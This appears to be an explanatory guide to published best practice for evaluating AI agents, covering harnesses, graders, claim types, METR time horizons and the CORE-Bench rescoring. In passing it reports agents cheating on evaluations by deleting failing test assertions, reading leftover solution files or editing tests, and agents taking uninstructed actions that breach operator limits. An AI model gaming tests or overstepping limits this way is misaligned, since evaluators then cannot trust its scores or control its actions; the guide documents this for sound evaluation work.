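# How to evaluate AI agents: the published guidance from model developers and third-party evaluators

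## What an agent evaluation consists of and who publishes guidance on it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. An agent evaluation tests the model and software together. The evaluator sets a task, lets the agent act, and checks what it did. Developers run these tests to see whether a product works and whether a new model could do serious harm. Independent evaluators and government institutes run them to check developers' claims. Since 2024, several of these organisations have published practical advice on running agent evaluations, all of it voluntary.

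Much of the advice concerns the setup around the model, because the setup changes the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of software that tracks progress and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a long task it never finishes in a plainer setup. A reader who sees only the model's name and a percentage cannot tell which setup the evaluator used.

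### How an agent test differs from a question-and-answer test

In a question-and-answer test, the model responds to a prompt, and a grader marks the response. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers building applications on the company's models, gives an example from online retail. The model reads a customer's message and returns one of five labels, among them "order_status" and "return_policy". Exactly one label is right for the message "What's the status of my order?", and a few lines of code can check it. A wrong label loses one mark and doesn't affect the other questions.

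Now suppose the shop wants the model to refund an order. The developer supplies tools, pieces of code that the model can call. One looks up an order and another issues a refund. The software then runs a loop. It sends the model instructions, the customer's message and a list of the tools. The model replies with a request, for example to look up order 4471. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text it sends the model on the next round. The model may then call the refund tool, ask the customer a question, or stop. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message or reaches a limit that the evaluator set.

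Each round builds on the one before, so a mistake in one carries into the next. If the model copies the order number wrongly, the lookup returns a stranger's order, the refund goes to the stranger, and the confirmation email describes a purchase the customer never made. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* presents this compounding of errors as one of the main reasons agents are hard to test. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, independently and with no chance to correct itself, completes all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

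However, the agent often has a chance to correct its mistake. The lookup may return a name that does not match the customer's, and a capable agent will then ask for the number again. The success rate over ten steps can therefore be much higher than the arithmetic implies, and an evaluator who stopped the test at the first mistake would miss these recoveries.

The evaluator has more to check when the system has more freedom, and OpenAI's developer guide explains what to check in each type of design. In a fixed workflow, the developer chains several model calls in a set order, and the evaluator can test each call separately. An agent picks its own tools, so the evaluator must also check whether it picked the right one and gave it the right input, such as an order number. If several agents share the work, such as one that sorts requests and another that handles orders, the evaluator must also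 check the handoffs between them.

Unlike a model answering a multiple-choice question, an agent may also find a solution that the test's designers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 did so on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Asked to book a flight, the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution, but the benchmark scored it as a failure.

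### The parts of an evaluation, on one refund

Anthropic defines its terms more fully than the other publishers do, and its post sketches a refund test that can illustrate nearly all of those terms.

A *task* is one test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. For example, an angry customer might ask for a refund because her kettle arrived broken. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund task, the shop's records must show the refund as processed and the support ticket as resolved. The agent must also have verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, and sent a confirmation.

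A *trial* is one attempt at the task. A model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent may refund the kettle on one trial and fail to on the next. Evaluators therefore run several trials.

The *environment* is whatever the agent can read and change during the task: the order database, the payment system, the ticket queue and the outgoing mail. An evaluator would use copies of these so that no real money moves. The test also needs a stand-in for the customer, and Anthropic notes that tests of conversational agents often use a second language model to play the user.

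The *agent harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model that makes it an agent. It supplies the prompts and tools, passes each result back to the model, and may also handle memory and retries. Anthropic states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The *evaluation harness* is separate software that the shop's customers would not use. It starts the trial, records every step, runs the graders and adds up the scores.

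The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result, and any reasoning the system recorded. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The agent's final message may not match the outcome. Suppose the transcript ends with "Your refund has been issued." The payment system may have processed the refund, rejected the call because the order number lacked a digit (an error the agent overlooked), or refunded the wrong order. An evaluator who reads only the final message will pass all three trials, and telling them apart requires checking the database. As Anthropic describes it, WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks a purchase by confirming that the order exists in the backend, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

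Checking only the outcome can also miss mistakes. If a customer is genuine, an agent that refunds anyone who asks will still leave the database in the correct state. The evaluator has to read the transcript to find out whether the agent verified her identity before paying.

A *grader* is the code, model or person that scores an outcome or a transcript. A task can have several graders. In the refund example, code checks the database and the tool calls, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

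The *budget* limits the turns, time, attempts, money, and tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) available in a trial. Anthropic's sketch allows ten turns. An agent that needs twelve will fail, and an accurate report would state that it could not issue the refund in ten turns.

*Safeguards* are measures that limit what a model or product will do, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding filters and monitors that block actions. The shop might run a monitor that stops any refund call made without an identity check. A trial with the monitor on tests the product as customers would use it, while a trial with it off shows what the agent does when nothing stops it. Both are reasonable to measure, but the evaluator has to state which setup the score comes from.

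The word "harness" has different meanings in different documents. OpenAI uses it for the software around the model, which Anthropic calls the agent harness. If a report states that two models ran "in the same harness", a reader used to OpenAI's terms will assume that both had the same prompts, tools and control logic. A reader used to Anthropic's terms might think it means the evaluation harness, in which case the models shared only the system that launched and scored the runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government bodies, instead uses "scaffold" and "evaluation framework". Other terms also vary between documents.

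| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | task, problem, test case | task | test item, sample |
| One attempt | trial | attempt | trial |
| Full record of an attempt | transcript, trace, trajectory | trajectory | task log |
| Software around the model | agent harness, scaffold | harness | scaffold |
| Software that runs the tests | evaluation harness | evaluation infrastructure | evaluation framework |
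| What assigns the score | grader | scorer | grader; "autograder" if it is a model |

### Who publishes the guidance, and for which readers

The oldest of the central documents is an example protocol published in March 2024 by METR, an independent research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It came with guidelines on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The protocol covers only the danger from AI systems that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck. This includes a stolen model directed by the thief, as well as a model with harmful goals of its own. METR states that the protocol would miss other serious risks, such as a model whose advice helps someone engineer a pandemic.

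METR labelled the protocol version 0.1 and offered it as a conservative early warning. The protocol converts results into a task length, measured in the time a human would need, and METR thought substantial catastrophic risk unlikely for a model that scored below one hour. OpenAI's playbook cites a METR estimate of about six hours for GPT-5.4, after reviewers had disallowed the successes that came from cheating. METR has changed its method since 2024, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but frontier models clearly exceed one hour. The threshold is therefore out of date, though the protocol's procedure remains useful.

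Anthropic published its post on its engineering blog in January 2026 for teams that build agents as products. It covers automated tests that a team can run during development, before real users are involved, with separate advice for coding, research, conversational and computer-use agents. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. METR's protocol has a different purpose and a larger scale, and is designed for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. A team doesn't need that protocol to check whether a recent change broke its agent's handling of refunds, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should not rely on Anthropic's approach.

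OpenAI's playbook, dated 29 May 2026, is for third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test its models) and readers of their reports. It covers what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how models compare. OpenAI says in a footnote that the playbook does not cover misalignment or propensity (whether a model tends to behave badly of its own accord). The company hopes the playbook will inform national and international standards.

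OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own agent software, reasoning that users are likely to rely on the same interface. That is a good reason, but it also means that OpenAI supplies part of the software used to test its own models.

The US government publishes guidance through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025 CAISI published a write-up on agents that cheat in evaluations. On 30 January 2026 NIST released a broader text, the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the announcement, the draft covers automated benchmarks of language models and agent systems, and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently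 test AI. It has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and recommends them mainly where time, expertise or money is short. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026.

The Network's document is the most international of the set and the least directly about agents. The Network includes bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute announced the document on 23 July as the Network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, including new ones,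 who want to run existing automated tests. The Network puts agent evaluations outside its scope, along with safeguard testing and studies of how much AI helps a human user, but says its practices also apply to many agent evaluations.

For the rest, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's protocol, and two research papers, by Rabanser and colleagues on the reliability of agents and by Zhu and colleagues on building agentic benchmarks. As of December 2026, NIST AI 800-2 is an unfinished draft, and METR's protocol is a version 0.1 from 2024. The boundary is also less strict than it looks, because the Network warns about models that delete failing test assertions or find solution files left in the testing environment, and only a system with tools can do either. The Network may return to the subject in later publications, and members discussed open questions about evaluating agents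 when they met in Seoul this summer.

US guidance published since then uses different terms. An executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new terms refer to the same kind of system. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an "SI agent" as typically consisting of at least one generative model and the scaffolding software that equips it with tools, which is close to Anthropic's definition.

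NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly produced that document, dated October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices cover what to do when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits, so they are much more relevant to keeping a test under control than to scoring it.

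Two further texts appeared in November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft, SP 2400-801, for comment until 22 February. The draft covers uplift, the help that a model gives to a person, rather than what an agent can do alone. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), which has many co-authors and was published by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, is about agents. It urges people who build evaluations to share methods, code and data so that others can scrutinise the results and reuse the work. That advice is in tension with the wish to keep test answers away from the models, since an agent with a web browser can read whatever an evaluator publishes.

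## Deciding what claim the evaluation is meant to support

An evaluator has to decide what the score is for before choosing a harness or a budget, because a setup that suits one purpose can be useless for another. OpenAI sorts evaluators' claims about frontier models into three kinds and recommends a different setup for each.

A *capability* claim is that a system can do a certain type of task when the setup draws out its strongest credible performance. The evaluator gives the model the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and explains why that setup fairly represents what such a user would have. The setup doesn't have to match the one used to test any other model.

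A *controlled comparison* is a claim that one system outperforms another under the same setup. The evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and either runs every system in the same harness or picks a small set of standard harnesses in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that a custom harness for each task and system would draw out more capability, but considers this impractical.

A *safeguard* claim is that the protections around a model hold against a particular kind of attacker. The evaluator holds the safeguards and the attacker's skill and resources fixed, then makes the attack as strong as that attacker could. Testing only simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts. OpenAI warns that a budget larger than the attacker would have can exaggerate the danger.

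### What a score of 40% can support

Suppose an evaluator gives model A 100 tasks, each of which is to break into a practice server. The harness is plain, each task has a limit of one million tokens, and the developer has switched off the safeguards. Model A solves 40 tasks, and model B solves 20 under the same conditions.

The result supports the claim that model A did better than model B in this setup, because chance would rarely produce a margin this large on 100 tasks.

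As a capability claim, 40% is only a lower bound. The harness may have dropped the model's early findings in long runs, and some runs may have hit the token limit while the model was still making progress. With a better harness and more tokens, model A might solve 60%. OpenAI calls this kind of avoidable shortfall a measurement failure, because the setup prevented the model from doing what the evaluator set out to measure.

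The 40% score was measured with the safeguards off, so it isn't evidence about how well they work. If the evaluator repeated the test with them on, the score could fall to 5%, but that wouldn't show how the safeguards hold up when someone tries to get past them. An expert who found a way around them might recover most of the 40%, or exceed it with a better harness.

### Showing that a model is below a threshold

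METR's 2024 protocol aims to "meaningfully bound" catastrophic risk, which means showing that a model's abilities stop short of a dangerous level. This is harder than showing that a model can do something. A few genuine successes prove an ability, but failures are weak evidence of inability because the setup may have caused them.

METR therefore asks that, if a safety argument depends on 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, the whole 95% confidence interval lie below it. If it doesn't, the evaluator either repeats the tasks until it does, with a statistical correction for stopping early, or treats the model as above the threshold. In the invented case, the interval around 40% runs from roughly 30% to 50%. If the developer had promised extra precautions at 45%, it would have to take them unless further runs narrowed the interval until all of it was below 45%.

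The evaluator then adjusts the score for what better elicitation or further training could add. More runs can't replace this adjustment, because repeating the test in a weak harness only gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs in that harness.

### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic divides tests by their place in a product's development. A capability suite measures what the agent can do well and should start with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to improve. A regression suite checks whether the agent still handles everything it used to, and its pass rate should stay near 100%.

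A regression suite should be easy because small drops in the score are then easier to distinguish from chance. If an agent passes each of 100 independent tasks 99% of the time, it will fail five or more in about one of every 300 runs of the suite, so a score of 95% strongly suggests that something has broken. If it passes each task only 40% of the time, it will score 36% or lower in about one of every four runs even when nothing has changed, so a four-point drop is very weak evidence that the agent got worse.

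Anthropic suggests that the tasks in a capability suite "graduate" to the regression suite once the agent has mastered the capability suite. The team then needs harder tasks. Anthropic describes how Qodo, a code review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's coding tests allowed only one attempt and missed the model's gains on longer work. Qodo built a new set of agent tests in response.

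In OpenAI's terms, a regression test is a controlled comparison between two versions of an agent, though they may differ in their prompt or tools rather than their model. OpenAI's scheme has no separate category for reliability. In comments on NIST's draft AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and want reliability to be a separate evaluation objective. On a 100-task test, two agents can both average 40%, one by solving the same 40 tasks every time and the other by solving each task on two attempts in five. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always solves, but the second agent has no such tasks.

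### Whether the test measures what the claim names

The Network tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define the "measurement construct", the specific concept or capability they want to measure. For example, "good at customer service" is too vague to test, but "refunds the right order, to a verified customer, within the shop's policy" is precise enough, and it clearly excludes tone. The Network also advises evaluators to measure the parts of a construct separately where they can. An agent may understand the refund policy but misuse the refund tool, and a single score would not show which went wrong.

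*Construct validity* means that a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. If every simulated customer is genuine and entitled to a refund, an agent that pays everybody will score 100%, and the test will have measured only whether it pays refunds. NIST gives a subtler example, in which people claim that a system is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured how accurately it answered maths problems.

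A result has *external validity* if it holds outside the test. It may not hold if the simulated customers write clear messages with an order number, while real ones send a blurred photograph and the words "it's broken". The Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, internal validity and reproducibility.

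These questions arise for all of OpenAI's claims, since even a well-controlled comparison can't support a claim if its tasks measure the wrong thing. If no existing benchmark fits an organisation's question, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) offers a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from the organisation's objectives.

### METR's time horizons as a controlled comparison

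OpenAI cites METR's work on time horizons as an example of a suitably fixed setup. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

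METR measures human times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and resources as the agents, and averaging the times of their successful attempts. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as pass or fail. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks (METR, 2026).

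METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The tasks, scoring and curve are the same for every agent, but the harness can vary. METR mostly uses two harnesses, which METR (2026) describes in a February post. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose each model's harness, then runs the model on a separate test set. Two models on METR's chart may therefore have used different harnesses from the same short list, which is the second option OpenAI allows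 for a controlled comparison.

METR had to rebuild the comparison in January 2026, when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. METR (2026) re-measured 14 of the 33 models on its earlier list. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR did not re-measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon on the old suite was 122 minutes. Comparing that figure with GPT-5's new one gives GPT-5 a lead of 75%, but its lead on the old suite was 13%.

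METR also tested how much of the change came from the software. It ran five models on the old tasks under both systems, and two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same horizons under both systems. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation explained most of the shift. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its later figures differ from these.

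Even with this care, a single time-horizon estimate is imprecise. On the old suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, because the models' results are correlated. METR still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

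METR has also used time horizons to argue that a model's risk is low. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessors. The top of the range matters most for that argument, which also relied on there being no worrying changes in the model's design and training.

### What a fixed setup can miss

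A standard harness can understate what a model can do if it lacks a feature the model relies on. OpenAI's example is compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long run as the text accumulates. For its February post, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-5 in Codex to test whether its own harnesses were limiting models' performance.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significant improvement. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that people mostly use these products interactively and check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. The test covered only two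 models, both from 2025, so a newer model may still lose more performance in a plain harness.

A fixed suite also runs out of hard tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It published its next measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A suite of only software-scored tasks would not have revealed that weakness.

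METR's time horizon may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter research tasks than METR's chart implies. METR itself acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If Naam is right, the chart is a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over to agents, but it can still show which model does better on METR's tasks.

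### Two agents, each in its own best harness

A vendor may want to compare its agent with a rival's, running each in the harness built for it. Suppose these are the success rates for every combination of model and harness, on the same tasks and with the same budget:

| | Vendor's harness | Rival's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | 62% | 48% |
| Rival's model | 50% | 55% |

The vendor publishes a score of 62% for its own system and 55% for its rival's. OpenAI would have the vendor label this a "system-to-system" comparison, which is the right kind for a customer choosing between two finished products. It doesn't show that the vendor has the better model, because that model leads by 12 points in the vendor's harness but trails by seven in the rival's. Something similar may happen in practice, since in METR's preliminary measurements Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better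 in Triframe.

A shared harness can still favour some models. OpenAI suggests Codex's open-source command-line version as a common harness for comparing coding agents, but it optimised Codex for its own models. METR's results show no sign that GPT-5 benefited from this, though METR did not try other companies' models in Codex in that test.

The label also doesn't show whether the vendor put equal effort into both agents. The vendor knows its own harness well and may have run the rival's on default settings. METR avoids most of this problem because it chooses from the same list of harnesses for every model and doesn't sell any of the models. A vendor could reduce the problem if it let the rival configure its own agent on practice tasks and then published both configurations with the scores.

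### Why claims about tendencies remain unresolved

OpenAI's playbook doesn't cover propensities, such as whether an agent admits that a refund has failed or tells the customer that the money is on its way. OpenAI says the field needs to learn more about how the harness affects propensity tests. A harness that supports longer work may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that appear. The Network's guidance leaves out propensity tests too.

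An evaluator running a capability test, such as whether a model *can* deceive a customer, should try hard to elicit the deception, because one clear case shows that it can. The same pressure spoils a test of how often the model *would* deceive customers, because the evaluator has helped to cause the behaviour.

Fixing the harness doesn't solve the problem either. With a limit of ten turns, a run may end before any refund fails. A harness with memory and retries lets the agent work through hundreds of orders, with many more failures to report or conceal. The same model could show very different rates of dishonesty in the two setups, so the evaluator would need to know which one is closer to how people will use the model, and before release that is partly a guess.

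## Specifying the tools and the agent harness, and tuning them

The same model can score nearly twice as high in one harness as in another. A name such as "ReAct" or "Codex" doesn't fully describe a harness, because two evaluators can start from the same published harness and give the model different tools, instructions and limits.

### What a harness specification should state

For a refund agent, a usable specification would cover at least these points, most of which OpenAI counts as parts of the harness:

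| Part | What to state | How it could change the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Each tool, what it can read or change, and any limits on its inputs | A refund tool with a cap of 100 rules out a mistake that an uncapped tool allows |
| Prompts | The full instructions, including the description of each tool | An agent that never receives the returns policy can't apply it |
| Context management | What the software does when the text outgrows what the model can read at once | The order number may drop out of view during a long complaint |
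| Memory | What the agent can save, and whether its notes survive into the next trial | Notes from an earlier trial could contain the right order number |
| Retries | Which failures the software repeats, and how many times | One timeout in the payment system ends the run in one harness but not in another |
| Control loop | How many model calls lie behind each action, and what each call does | A second model that reviews refunds may catch a wrong order |
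| Stopping rule | What ends the run | An agent that can stop at any time may stop before it closes the ticket |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines describe agents that submit an answer without checking it, with plenty of tokens left. A harness can often fix this by showing the agent its remaining token budget and reminding it to check, so a specification should mention any such reminder.

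The specification should also include the model's settings. The Network asks evaluators to report the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and to document the provider that served the model. Providers can run the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, which may change its abilities.

Commercial harnesses also change often, so the version number matters. Snorkel AI, a data company, lists the model, harness, effort level and harness version for each run on its leaderboard for code quality. Two entries are for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, so the model and harness names alone don't identify a run. One used version 0.153.3 at extra-high effort, scored 32% on the leaderboard's ranking measure and cost $3.87 per checkpoint. The other used version 0.159.2 at medium effort, scored 29% and cost $1.33 per checkpoint.

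### What the tools can read and change

A list of tool names doesn't show what an agent can do. A tool called "orders" might only look up orders, or might also edit and delete them. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 account of a workshop with about 140 experts, offers two ways to sort tools. NIST intended these methods mainly for developers describing their agents to others, but evaluators can also use them to describe the agents they test.

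One way to sort tools is by purpose. Some, such as web search or database lookup, help a model perceive its environment. Others, such as a calculator or a scratchpad, help it reason. A third group lets it act, for example by running code, logging in to a website or making a phone call.

The other way combines what a tool can change with whether the agent works among resources that its operator trusts. NIST gives an example of each combination:

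| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Retrieving documents to help answer a question | Using one application through its own interface | A coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted environment | Research across the open web | Using a browser | Operating a whole computer |

In the refund test, the order lookup is read-only and the refund tool is a constrained write, since it can pay out at most 100. The order database is trusted, but the customer's message is untrusted because a customer can type "your manager has already approved this" whether or not it is true. One agent can belong in both rows of the table, so it is safer to state permissions and trust for each tool than for the agent as a whole.

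One tool can also let an agent bypass the restrictions on another. An agent with a command line can often do anything that the account running its commands can do. If that account has the database password, the agent may be able to change the database even though its lookup tool is read-only. NIST mentions code execution as a tool that could be almost unlimited unless the developer constrains it.

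These details affect the score as well as safety. An agent that can install missing software will finish tasks that an agent without that permission would fail. An agent that can edit the tests may pass by changing them, and NIST reports that CAISI and other evaluators have found agents using their tools to cheat. Readers who know the permissions can at least tell which kinds of cheating were possible.

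### Keeping a long run going with compaction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each round of a task adds 2,000, the window is full after 100 rounds. The harness can then end the run, drop the oldest text, or replace the earlier text with a shorter version (*compaction*). Compacting the full window to 20,000 tokens makes room for another 90 rounds.

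OpenAI tested compaction with its own model, GPT-5.5, on its cyber ranges, which are practice networks for an agent to break into. The model performed better when the harness used compaction as the run grew longer. These tasks needed long sequences of tool use, whereas a refund that takes eight turns would never fill the context window, so compaction would make no difference to it.

Compaction can also do harm. An agent that finds a password in round 12 may need it in round 140, and if the summary mentions only "credentials on the mail server", the agent will have to look for the password again. METR lists among the common causes of failure summaries that leave out important information and summaries so long that the agent still runs out of room. The evaluator should therefore specify when compaction starts, what writes the summary and what the harness keeps word for word, rather than just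 writing "with compaction".

### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code, installs its dependencies, runs it, and answers questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares agents on shared benchmarks, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on it in late 2025 and reported a score of 42%. The same model's score later rose to 95%.

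Anthropic briefly reports that one of its researchers found rigid grading, ambiguous tasks and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after bug fixes and a switch to "a less constrained scaffold". Most of the account concerns grading, so a reader might assume that grading explains most of the rise.

HAL's own account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates the effect of changing the harness from that of correcting the grading. HAL had used CORE-Agent, a harness it built so that it could swap models in and out. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead, and it scored 78% under the original grading, 36 points higher than with CORE-Agent. HAL then corrected the grading, which raised the score another 17 points to 95%.

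The grading errors came from a rule meant to be fair. HAL had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval around its results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval allowed almost no variation, and the grader rejected answers that differed from that number by tiny amounts. In Anthropic's example, the correct answer was listed as 96.124991…, and the grader marked 96.12 wrong. Other tasks were so ambiguous that an answer based on a valid reading could fail. HAL checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks by hand and accepted them all. It also removed one task because the paper's dataset was no longer online.

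The percentages match 19 of 45 tasks in CORE-Agent, 35 of 45 in Claude Code, and 42 of the remaining 44 after the corrections. (That is a net gain of seven rather than eight, so one task probably counted as a pass already.)

The split between harness and grading is still approximate, because HAL published no corrected score for the CORE-Agent run and the old grader may have wrongly rejected some of its answers. CORE-Agent's score would be about 43% if the corrections changed none of those rejections, and about 61% if they reversed eight. With correct grading, the gain from the harness would therefore still be large, between 34 and 52 points.

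Claude Code was also cheaper. HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives these scores under the original grading, with the cost of running the whole benchmark:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% ($169) | 78% ($87) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% ($92) | 62% ($68) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% ($100) | 47% ($66) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% ($412) | 42% ($332) |

Opus 4.1 has the highest score of the four models in CORE-Agent and the lowest in Claude Code. Each figure comes from a single run on 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's loss of nine points is only four tasks and could be chance. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is much less likely to be chance. The two Sonnet models ran in CORE-Agent with a high reasoning setting, and the leaderboard doesn't give the setting for Claude Code, so the harness may not be the only difference. Opus 4.5 scored only 33% in HAL's general-purpose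 harness, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

HAL offers two possible explanations for the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. The figures don't show which is right, but HAL concluded that its assumption that model and harness are only loosely linked might no longer hold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who used HAL's data to estimate the effects of harnesses, argue that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which harness someone is running as which model.

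### Which harness to use

Anthropic tells product teams that the test agent should work roughly as the production agent does. If the shop's refund agent has no web browser, the test agent shouldn't have one either. The Network similarly advises that tests reflect real use as far as practical, for instance in prompt format and style of interaction.

OpenAI asks for either the strongest credible harness or a shared one, depending on the claim being made. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks for the best available harness and tells evaluators who have several versions to use the one that performs best.

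These rules conflict less than they seem to. The shop wants to know how its own agent will behave next week, so a better harness that it doesn't use is irrelevant. Someone assessing whether a model could help a thief break into the shop has no reason to assume the thief will use the shop's software. The conflict matters in practice when an outside evaluator has time to set up only one harness. OpenAI's request for a Codex baseline on its own models partly addresses this. The baseline is a minimum, so evaluators can still use a stronger harness.

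### A developer's own product as the common floor

The CORE-Bench result is good evidence for the Codex rule, even though it involved a different company's product. HAL's standard harness missed nearly half of what Opus 4.5 could do in Claude Code, and a single $87 run in Claude Code revealed the problem. Developers can train their models to work well with their own harnesses, which outside evaluators usually can't do.

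*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the recent improvement in practical ability to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models. It criticizes METR's chart for missing this improvement because METR doesn't test models in either product. A METR commenter replied that METR had tested both. The post also mistakes Inspect, the evaluation software, for METR's own agent harness.

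METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is the best evidence against assuming that a developer's product is stronger. It found no significant gain from either product over METR's own harnesses. One of the models was Opus 4.5, the same model that gained 36 points on CORE-Bench. The tasks differed between the two comparisons, but so did the baseline harnesses. METR picks a harness for each model using practice tasks, whereas HAL applied one standard design to every model. A developer's product probably helps most when the alternative harness is poor or out of date. An evaluator often can't tell in advance whether that is the case, which is a reason to run the product once.

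It may also be unclear which product should set the floor. Snorkel AI's page for *Agents' Last Exam* lists MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in building financial models. GPT-6 Astra passes 16 of them (15.8%) in Codex and eight (7.9%) in ChatGPT, both OpenAI products. Codex is the better choice here if the floor is meant to catch understated capability. OpenAI chose Codex because it wanted the floor to reflect what users will rely on, but many of them use ChatGPT.

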